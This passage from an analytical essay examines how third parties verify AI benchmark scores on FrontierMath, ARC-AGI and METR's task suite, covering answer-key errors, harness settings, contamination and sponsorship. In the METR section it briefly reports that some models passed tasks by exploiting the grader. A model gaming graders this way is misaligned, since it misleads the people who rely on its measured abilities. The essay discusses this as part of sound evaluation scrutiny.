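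Before submitting, the model can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. Epoch AI says the current limit is a million tokens per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the harness requires the model to submit an answer in its next message, so that a long attempt still ends with an answer to grade.

Epoch publishes its prompt and harness code. It publishes full logs for the sample problems, which now number twelve, but only the score for the private ones. Outsiders can therefore inspect the conditions of Epoch's test in detail, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's, and can repeat the test on the samples.

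Epoch gives each change to its method a version number and a dated changelog entry. The tenfold increase in the token limit became version 1.1.0 in November 2025, and Epoch then reran a selection of recent, strong models under the new limit. A few days later, in version 1.1.1, Epoch began accepting runs in which up to 2 percent of the attempts had failed for technical reasons. These entries help anyone comparing scores from different months, because some of the difference may come from Epoch's settings.

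Epoch meant to run GPT-5 32 times at high reasoning effort, but a bug in its system set the effort to medium. Epoch disclosed the error in a footnote, along with a corrected score of 27 percent for the high setting, two points above the medium score.

### What a rerun needs from the company

Epoch usually has to run a commercial model on its developer's servers, so the result depends partly on how well those servers work. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro soon after release, the runs on 3 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems failed even after at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model scored 19 percent but could have scored as high as 25 percent without the failures. Grok 4 had errors on 8 of the 48, which Epoch also generally counted as wrong, saying the evaluation was highly time-sensitive. Grok 4 solved one of the other 40 problems, so it could in principle have solved nine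 in total, but at that rate it would probably have solved none of the eight.

xAI, which paid for that test without asking for confidentiality, recommended a cap of 128,000 tokens on each response, and Epoch adopted it for Tier 4. Advice like this can be entirely sensible, since developers know their models best. It does mean that a paying company had some influence on the settings, and the reason readers know is that Epoch wrote it down.

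Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another firm's servers to keep the problems from the developer. To check that the hosted copy was as good as the original, Epoch first compared the two on public benchmarks and found no difference. However, the host's servers failed so often that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 and retried each until it finished. Because the sample contains about a third of the problems, the standard error is roughly 1.7 times as large as it would be on the full set.

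Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on the ChatGPT website before the model had an API. The model could search the web there, and Epoch's staff graded its answers by hand. Epoch later tested it again in its usual harness. The model solved six Tier 4 problems each time, but only four were the same in both runs, so the matching totals did not mean that the rerun had reproduced the result exactly.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent went through a more limited check. OpenAI carried out 16 runs itself and Epoch graded the answers, so the check verified only the grading. OpenAI still chose the harness, the budget and the model version.

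### How the errors came to light

All of these runs relied on Epoch's answer key. When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7 percent of the problems were faulty because of an ambiguous statement, a wrong answer or a defective marking script. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and cautiously assumed an error rate of 10 percent.

Early evidence had hinted that the error rate might be higher than Epoch's estimate. Before release, a second mathematician had reviewed each problem without knowing who wrote it. A further review of 35 problems, described in the benchmark's technical report, found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Two faulty problems out of 35 would be 6 percent, in line with Epoch's estimate. Counting missing assumptions as serious faults could raise the total to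 eight, or 23 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 39.

Epoch corrected two errors in Tier 4 in January 2026. One was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the models' saved answers, and five models gained a point. The other was in a problem's wording, which meant the saved answers were to the wrong question. Epoch reran the corrected problem with every model that had scored over 10 percent, and two solved it. All the models that gained from either correction were OpenAI's. Without the corrections, GPT-5.2 Pro's record score would have been 27 percent instead of 31. Epoch also corrected the statement of one public sample problem that month.

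On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that a much larger, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical".

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
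| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

By May, the AI-assisted review had flagged a third of the problems, about 117. The final count of faulty problems was 147, so at least 30 more turned up in the last month. Epoch's notices outline the procedure but don't break the errors down by type, so readers can't tell how many problems had wrong answers and how many had faulty wording.

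Using AI to find the errors was probably unavoidable, since the problems take specialists so long and human reviewers had already missed most of the faults once. But the method was most likely to miss errors in problems that no model could handle, because a model can raise a well-founded objection to an answer only if it can get most of the way through the problem. Reviewers could also have changed a correct answer because several models agreed on a wrong one. The human review was meant to prevent this.

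### Running models again on the same faulty key

Epoch's October 2025 post is the clearest example of what repeated runs can't detect. To find out how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 were within reach of the models of the time, Epoch ran GPT-5 on them 32 times. A single run solved 29 percent of the problems, and the 32 runs together solved 46 percent. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points for the second run down to 1.5 points for the last sixteen. Epoch then pooled these with 95 other runs of various models, and the 127 runs together solved 165 problems, or 57 percent.

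Epoch estimated that even unlimited reruns would leave the total below 70 percent. It allowed 10 percent for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20 percent were probably too hard for current models. As a further check, it randomly chose ten problems that no run had solved and had GPT-5 try each another 100 times, but GPT-5 solved none of them.

The audit later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, which leaves 172 sound ones, or 57 percent. The share of problems solved was also 57 percent, though this is partly coincidence. Some faulty problems were probably still solvable because a model could guess the intended question, and some sound ones were surely too hard. But errors in the answer key must have caused much of the levelling-off that Epoch attributed mainly to the limits of the models. If the recorded answer is wrong, a correct answer fails on every attempt,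 whichever company's model gives it. Epoch had taken such shared failures as a sign that the models had similar skills.

A simple formula describes the effect. Let $e$ be the share of faulty problems, $p$ the model's success rate on the sound ones, and $m$ the rate at which its answers match the recorded answer on the faulty ones. The expected score is then

$$s = (1-e)\,p + e\,m$$

If $m$ is close to zero, a perfect model would have scored only about 57 percent on the old Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about half of these problems, which would be 87 percent of the sound ones. The same reasoning applies to o3. OpenAI's lower figure and Epoch's rerun were both about 10 percent, but both relied on the answers that Epoch's authors had supplied, so their agreement was not evidence that those answers were right.

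The formula may also explain why the order of the models changed little. With $m$ near zero, every score shrinks by the same factor, so a better model still scores higher, though a true lead of 20 points looks like 11. Epoch reports that rankings on version 2 are similar and that all scores are higher. This is more reassuring for people who used FrontierMath to compare models than for those who used it to judge how much mathematics a model could do. However, an error can affect some companies more than others, as the two corrections of January 2026 showed.

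Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws on secondary leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35 to 72.5 percent on Tier 4 and attributes most of the gain to the corrected problems. That is barely possible. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems, and the new one to 29 or 30 of the 41 that remained. Epoch corrected only twelve, so for the correction to explain a gain of twelve or more, GPT-5.5 would have had to fail all twelve before and solve all twelve afterwards, even though it had solved at most 17 of the 29 that Epoch left unchanged. The correction would more naturally have produced a score near 60 percent. Chance or different settings in the two runs probably account for the rest.

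The wrong answers could also be used to test for contamination. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the private problems in Tiers 1–3, and if the faults were evenly spread, about 100 of those problems were faulty. Where the fault was a wrong recorded answer, a model trained on the solutions might give that answer, but a model that reasoned correctly would almost never do so. Epoch has both the old and new answer keys, so wherever it also kept the models' answers, as it did for the grader error in January, it could count how often OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers and compare that with models from companies that never saw the solutions. Unlike a comparison with the holdout set, this would not depend on whether two groups of problems are equally hard. The changelog for version 2 does not include such a count.

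### Where scores stand

Epoch keeps the version 1 results on a separate page. Epoch has scored a selection of notable models on version 2, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* from Backlist, a news digest that relays Epoch's posts. The other models' old scores cannot be reliably converted into new ones, because the effect of the errors depends on which problems a model could solve.

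When version 2 came out, Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 private problems, for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the same announcement first gave Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, a score of 87.8 percent, then 78 and finally 83. The drop from 87.8 to 78 percent is a difference of four problems. The score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83 to 80.5 percent and back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

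Scores this high are evidence that the corrected key is mostly right, because a model is unlikely to match a long number in the key by coincidence. Astra's result is weaker evidence than it looks, since OpenAI had access to many of the solutions. But Anthropic had no such access, and Fable 5's answers matched the key on about 36 of the 41 problems. The best model now misses only one problem, so the test can hardly measure further progress.

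Epoch's newest benchmark has no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem, which also removes much of the uncertainty about computing that surrounded o3. Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent. A result can still be wrong if the conjecture was mistranslated into Lean, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that 50 of the translations came from an existing Google project and that AI wrote the other 18 under Epoch's direction. They have passed an initial review, but Epoch cautions that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

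## ARC Prize Verified: hidden tests run by their owner under an outside panel

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, recognises a score on its hidden puzzles only if the foundation ran the model itself. Since November 2025 it has called this service ARC Prize Verified, and a small panel of academics oversees it. Epoch, by contrast, reran FrontierMath after OpenAI had announced its own numbers.

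A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The model gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs on each level, compared with the median for the people who completed that level.

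Ordinary people can solve these puzzles, which gives the foundation an easy way to check its answer keys. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's contest, each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved independently by at least two members of the public. Nobody could test FrontierMath this way, because its problems take specialists hours or days.

### Which scores come from which tasks

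ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: one public, one semi-private and one private. The Verified Leaderboard, where the well-known commercial models appear, uses the semi-private set. The foundation uses the private set to decide its yearly contest on Kaggle, a platform for programming competitions. In 2025 ARC Prize planned to score the contest's live leaderboard on semi-private tasks and use the private ones only once, after entries closed.

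Contest entries must run on the competition's own machines, so commercial models can't be tested on the private set. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted this in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, which she wrote before joining the panel. The verified scores of commercial models therefore always come from tasks that have been sent to an outside server. The double-blind pilot of 2026 tried to remove this exposure.

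### How a verification run works

ARC Prize chooses which models to test. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, a commercial service normally qualifies only if it earns more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that companies of that size need models that work across many tasks, and so have less reason to tune them to one benchmark. That assumption is doubtful, since a large company also gains a lot of publicity from a record score.

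ARC Prize's staff then write a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limit, and run the test with software that anyone can download. They leave extra tools off by default, and they rule out web search because a model's queries could leak the hidden tasks. They run the test only once, and a run on semi-private tasks may cost at most $10,000.

For the public tasks, ARC Prize publishes the model's answers, the time and cost of each run, and the score on every task. Outsiders can repeat that part of the measurement and look for faults in the harness or the scoring. For the semi-private tasks, they have to rely on ARC Prize's figures. ARC Prize promises to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public, and it does not let sponsors delay results.

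The company must first sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to keep the tasks its servers receive. This promise matters because almost anyone can solve the puzzles, even though ARC Prize keeps the answers to itself. In 2024 the foundation put the price of a human solution at about $5, so a company that kept the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 could buy a full answer key for about $500. Outsiders can't check whether companies delete the tasks, and ARC Prize acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time".

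ARC Prize has enforced this condition at least once. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a requirement to retain users' data for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the model's documentation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. The two organisations presumably found a solution later, because ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows Fable 5 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, though it has no ARC-AGI-3 score for the model.

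### New versions and the search for leaks

Besides the agreements, ARC Prize relies on releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. A leak then damages only an old set, provided that readers ignore scores on that set. But ARC Prize still runs the old sets on new models. It lists ARC-AGI-1 scores for 37 entries from 13 developers between 9 June and 20 November 2026, and each of those tests sent the hidden tasks to outside servers again.

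The foundation also tracks the gap between a model's public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so their models should score somewhat higher on them if the two sets are equally hard. If the gap shrinks over time, the hidden tasks may have leaked. This check works only while models still fail a fair number of tasks. Ten recent entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and models that strong will show almost no gap whether or not anything leaked. The identical scores also suggest that these models all miss the same one or two tasks. Those tasks may be very hard, or their answer keys may be wrong, as many of FrontierMath's were.

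A stricter rule applies to outside programmers who submit their own open-source systems. ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results agree to within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Three points is very tight for two sets of 120 tasks. For a system that solves half of each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1}{120}+\frac{1}{120}\right)} \approx 0.065$$

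or 6.5 points. Chance alone would push such a system outside the 3-point band almost two times in three. ARC Prize matched the two sets for difficulty, which should reduce the spread. But if a system's chance of solving each task varies as widely as in Miller's worked example, it would still miss the band more than half the time. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

### What the panel has done

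ARC Prize announced the panel together with the Verified programme and named four members: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. They were to audit the testing method, oversee how the foundation uses its hidden tests, and help write a public guide to good practice. ARC Prize said it expected to add more members soon.

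A year later, the panel was smaller and its role seemed more limited. The testing policy as of late November 2026 lists three members, and Van den Broeck is not among them. According to the policy, they provide "a high-level review of our policy and approach" and don't review every individual result. ARC Prize's board may also ask them for a second opinion on which claims to verify or how to handle a suspected violation.

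The panel does not appear to have published any findings. ARC Prize's *Blog* lists no audit or guide among its posts up to May 2026, and the November policy mentions neither. The members may well have given useful advice in private, but readers have no outside report showing whether ARC Prize followed its own rules on a particular day.

### The o3 that ARC Prize tested and the o3 that OpenAI sold

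On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its 25.2 percent score on FrontierMath, ARC Prize's staff and OpenAI's executives presented o3's results on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per task and 87.5 percent with 1,024, which used about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI chose both settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

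Only the 75.7 percent score qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 cost limit. ARC Prize had to estimate the costs because o3 had no price yet, and it has since revised them. It now lists $2,680 for the smaller run and $456,000 for the larger, at $80 per million tokens. One row of its table, for a run on public tasks, seems to preserve an earlier estimate of about $600 per million. At that price the smaller run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit, so whether the score qualified depended on the estimated price.

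OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained this o3 on 75 percent of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since those tasks are meant for practice. At the time, ARC Prize had not tested a version without the ARC training, so it couldn't tell how much of the score came from practice with ARC puzzles and how much from general ability.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the model was different from the one in ARC Prize's December report. ARC Prize added a notice to that report, began calling the earlier model "o3-preview", and tested the new one. The released o3 scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On the new ARC-AGI-2, it scored below 3 percent at both settings.

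Technical failures also affected the new scores. At medium effort, o3 returned answers for only 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. If all seven had been right, the model would have scored 60 percent. At high effort it answered only 37 tasks and got 82 percent of those right, but the quick answers came mostly on easier tasks, so ARC Prize refused to rank the result. The product's best setting therefore never got a valid score, which might have shown a smaller drop from 75.7 percent. How much of the drop came from the different model, reduced computing or the missing ARC training is also unknown.

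ARC Prize had reported accurately on the model it was given in December. It could verify who ran the test, on which tasks and with what result, but it couldn't itself make sure that customers would get the same model. It learned from OpenAI that they didn't. With permanent identifiers for model versions, as Bucknall and colleagues propose, readers could have seen that the December score did not come from the released product.

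### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

In ARC-AGI-3 a model learns a game over hundreds of moves, so what it can remember between moves matters a great deal. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness had made its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a verified score of 7.8 percent, forget. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest part.

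Bigio and Sanders changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on games that anyone can study, so the result is not verified. But both runs used the same model and games, so the comparison is good evidence that the harness affects scores.

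Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder reported that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize therefore tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways, and published both sets of results on 3 September 2026. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context, which in Astra's case means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, with costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

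| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

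Each headline figure is the best of six scores, which makes little difference for the adapter, where every score is at least 96.7 percent. In the Standard harness, though, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Astra may behave that way when it can't retain its reasoning, or single runs may vary a lot. Because ARC Prize doesn't repeat its runs, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

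The gap between Astra's scores on the two harnesses is also evidence against contamination, because it suggests that Astra worked the games out as it played. A model that had memorised the hidden games would know the solutions at every move, so it shouldn't lose 37 points when the software discards its reasoning.

All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that the testing policy allows for a semi-private run. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also limit the leaderboard to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. In 2024 the foundation kept o3's score of 87.5 percent off its leaderboard because of the same limit. It gave no reason for the exception in its report on Astra, and the cap was still in the policy in November. An outside panel could catch this sort of departure if it reviewed individual results.

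### Which figure to quote

The press mostly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement. TNW also reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6 percent, while the published post gave 99.99 percent, a figure that does not appear in ARC Prize's table.

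OpenAI sells the adapter's features to any customer, and ARC Prize has published its testing code for both harnesses. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* therefore overstates the case against the higher score when it describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. Better harnesses also help other companies' models. According to TNW, Nvidia built one in which Claude Opus 5, which had a verified score of 30.2 percent, cleared every level.

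OpenAI is right that a test that erases a model's reasoning underestimates what customers can do with the model. ARC Prize is right that companies' scores are easier to compare when every model works under the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI, a system able to learn anything a human can, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The lower score is better for comparing the model with earlier ones, while the higher score better reflects what the product can do, but both are hard to interpret unless the harness is named. ARC Prize also said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and fixed goals.

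It promised to report both figures from then on and to label them clearly, but its own list of results gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-6, 99.95 percent. That score is in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78 percent, and the list names no harness for either, so readers could easily make the comparison that TNW had to correct.

Newer entries have the same problem. By 20 November 2026 ARC Prize had listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These scores probably come from the companies' own adapters, in which case they don't show how the three models would rank under equal conditions. They also mean that, well before its first anniversary, ARC-AGI-3 stopped separating the best models, so releasing a new version each year may no longer be enough.

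### Sponsorship by the companies under test

Along with the panel, ARC Prize announced donations from five AI laboratories to develop ARC-AGI-3. The money was meant for more and better games, the software behind them and outreach to researchers. ARC Prize has also accepted free computing from companies it tests, including credits from OpenAI for its April 2025 tests.

The foundation replies that donations have no effect on what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks and no say in the design of the benchmarks. The foundation discloses all donors, and staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. This arrangement is much better than Epoch's with FrontierMath, where the sponsor owned the problems and had most of the solutions. Having five competing sponsors also helps, because a favour to one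 would harm the other four.

ARC Prize's record mostly supports its reply. It used OpenAI's credits to produce scores far below the ones that had made o3 famous. It turned down Fable 5 when Anthropic's publicity was at its peak, and it published Astra's 62.7 percent on launch day.

There are also signs of closeness between ARC Prize and OpenAI. In its 2024 report on o3, ARC Prize looked forward to working with OpenAI and others "to continue to design next-gen, enduring AGI benchmarks", which is in tension with its later rule that sponsors have no influence on design. Its president, Greg Kamradt, is quoted in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calling Astra "the best model we’ve ever tested". And the foundation introduced the Provider Adapter after what Chollet called "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models. There were good technical reasons for the change, and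 other companies can benefit from it. But OpenAI had asked for it, it raised OpenAI's score by 37 points, and the panel has published no opinion on it.

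## METR's task suite: what released examples show about withheld tasks

ARC Prize publishes scores and costs for its hidden puzzles but no results for individual tasks. METR, a research nonprofit, also withholds most of its tasks, but it publishes the outcome of each attempt and its figure for how long each task takes a person. Outsiders can therefore redo most of METR's calculations without seeing the tasks, and several have done so.

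The calculations produce a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

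Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $p$ is the model's chance of solving it, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half, which for GPT-4 is about four minutes.

### Which tasks are public

The current version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks from three sources. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts the tasks whose statements and solutions are both public:

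| Source | Tasks | Human time per task | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 |
| HCAST | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | 28 |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | 5 |

Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) tasks are single steps in a programmer's day, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR's staff wrote them to measure weak early models like GPT-2, which fail all longer tasks. METR has published an example, a description of the five question types, and the results.

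HCAST covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR withholds most of the tasks, and in 2025 it offered a small subset on request. But the paper that introduced HCAST briefly describes every task, so the public knows roughly what the withheld ones involve. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the task is to use a graphics processor to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. They rate this task at eight hours.

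RE-Bench consists of five public, open-ended machine-learning research problems, such as repairing a model with a scrambled embedding table. METR keeps the solutions in compressed files so that web crawlers don't pick them up, and asks developers not to train on them.

Task summaries help with the second of the seven doubts about a secret test, whether the tasks measure what the suite's name implies. The summaries show that "long tasks" here means self-contained software work with automatic grading, so readers can judge how closely that resembles a real job. But readers can't tell from a summary whether a task has an ambiguous instruction or a faulty grader.

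Developers can also use the summaries to decide what to train on. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that a company could read the HCAST descriptions and buy training tasks that resemble them. The author doesn't accuse any company of doing this, and thinks companies have commercial reasons to train on such work anyway. Whatever the motive, this training could improve a model's performance on METR's tasks faster than on software work in general, even if its training data included none of the withheld tasks.

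### How private the private tasks are

The label "private" covers several situations, according to a programmer who wrote one of the HCAST tasks. abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, lists four levels:

- **fully_private**: only METR has seen and used the task.
- **public_problem**: the task is somewhere online, but the solution isn't.
- **public_solution**: both are online.
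- **easy_to_memorize**: the solution is online and looks especially easy for a model to memorise.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that 32 tasks in the original suite were fully private, 22 had a public problem, 17 had a public solution and 18 had an easily memorised public solution. Two more were labelled "semi_private", which he didn't explain. So 57 of these 91 tasks had at least their problem online in 2025.

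METR's later count of 28 public HCAST tasks includes only tasks with both the problem statement and the solution online. Kwa counted 35 such tasks, and METR's removal of 15 tasks for version 1.1 could explain the difference. Because the later count excludes tasks with only the problem statement online, some tasks that METR now treats as private may have statements that anyone can read.

The labels also depend on what METR can find out. The task by abstractapplic counts as fully private, but METR could not have known if its author had reused the idea elsewhere or posted a solution. When METR tests a commercial model, the tasks normally go to the developer's servers, so even the fully private ones are semi-private in the sense used for ARC-AGI. METR does require hosts not to retain the tasks.

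### Recomputing results without the tasks

METR's data file has a row for each attempt, with the model, the task, whether the model succeeded, and how long the task takes a human. Another column records whether that time was measured on people who did the task or estimated. METR also publishes its analysis code, so an outsider can recalculate every time horizon and the rate at which horizons have grown, drop any group of tasks, or fit a different curve.

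abstractapplic did this and reproduced METR's main results. The trend pointed to models completing month-long tasks before 2030, and dropping every task with an estimated human time barely changed that. A second attempt, using only fully private tasks, moved the date to 2039, which suggested that public tasks were driving the trend.

METR's staff soon noticed that the filter had mistakenly removed SWAA as well, which METR had never published. Without SWAA's tasks, the shortest in the suite, the early models solve nothing and get no time horizon, so the trend is based on about two years of models instead of six. With SWAA restored, the date moved back to mid-2030. Kwa estimated that the original filter made the error bars on the trend 6.9 times as wide, with a factor of 2.3 from having 32 tasks instead of 170 and a factor of 3 from the shorter period. abstractapplic corrected the post.

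Both sides of the METR dispute had the same numbers, so they could trace their disagreement to one filter. The argument over FrontierMath never got that far, because Epoch and OpenAI could each say only that the other's conditions had been different.

*How to game the METR plot* had a similar outcome. Its author suspected that the relationship between human time and success held only because of the very short SWAA tasks. A commenter refitted the line without those tasks and found almost the same slope but a much weaker correlation, with human time explaining about half of the variation in success instead of 83 percent.

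METR itself has tested how public tasks affect its horizon estimates. In March 2026 it recalculated all its horizons using only the private tasks, and most 50 percent horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at training a small chatbot, a task on which the previous version of the model had never succeeded. On three other tasks, the success rate rose from 25–50 percent to 86–100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in its own simple checks. METR attributes the higher success rates to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimisation problems, and cites other tests where the model did well at the same kind of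 work.

That explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because METR's suite contains no withheld RE-Bench tasks. If it did, METR could compare the model's success on the public and withheld tasks, as Epoch does with its holdout sets. Leaving out the public tasks also leaves out this whole type of problem, so there is no way to separate contamination from a real gain in skill.

### The correction of March 2026

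On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that lay entirely in its analysis. To fit each curve, its software was supposed to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that made the observed results most likely. Instead it maximised

$$C \cdot L - \beta^2$$

where $L$ is the logarithm of the likelihood and $C$ was 10. The second term penalises steep curves, so every curve came out a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50 percent line further to the right, which made their horizons too long. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less.

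METR corrected the error by raising $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and recalculating the horizons without rerunning any models. Anyone with the data and code can repeat the calculation and compare the results before and after. If METR had published only the horizons, readers could not have checked the error or the correction.

Reanalysing published results can't reveal faults in the tasks, though, just as Epoch's repeated runs couldn't reveal the errors in FrontierMath's answer key. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 of the original suite's 170 tasks for version 1.1 and changed the definitions of 40 more. It also revised the human time estimates of 26 tasks, including 13 of those 40. METR says it generally made the removals and changes because descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could pass a task by exploiting the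 grader. Not every change means that a task was broken, but the 55 tasks removed or redefined are 32 percent of the original suite.

### What the difficulty distribution reveals

A difficulty distribution shows how many tasks fall at each level of difficulty, which METR measures by how long the tasks take humans. It lets readers see where a measurement is based on many tasks or only a few, without revealing anything about the tasks' content.

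*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model solved about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity exercises, and the author suspects that Anthropic deliberately avoided training for them.

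Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the 95 percent intervals considerably, though they are still wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The new estimate is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

The longest tasks also have the least reliable human times. METR measured times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Those five may well be the five RE-Bench tasks, where testers had a fixed eight-hour limit and METR set the pass mark at their average result. If so, no HCAST task of eight hours or more has a measured time.

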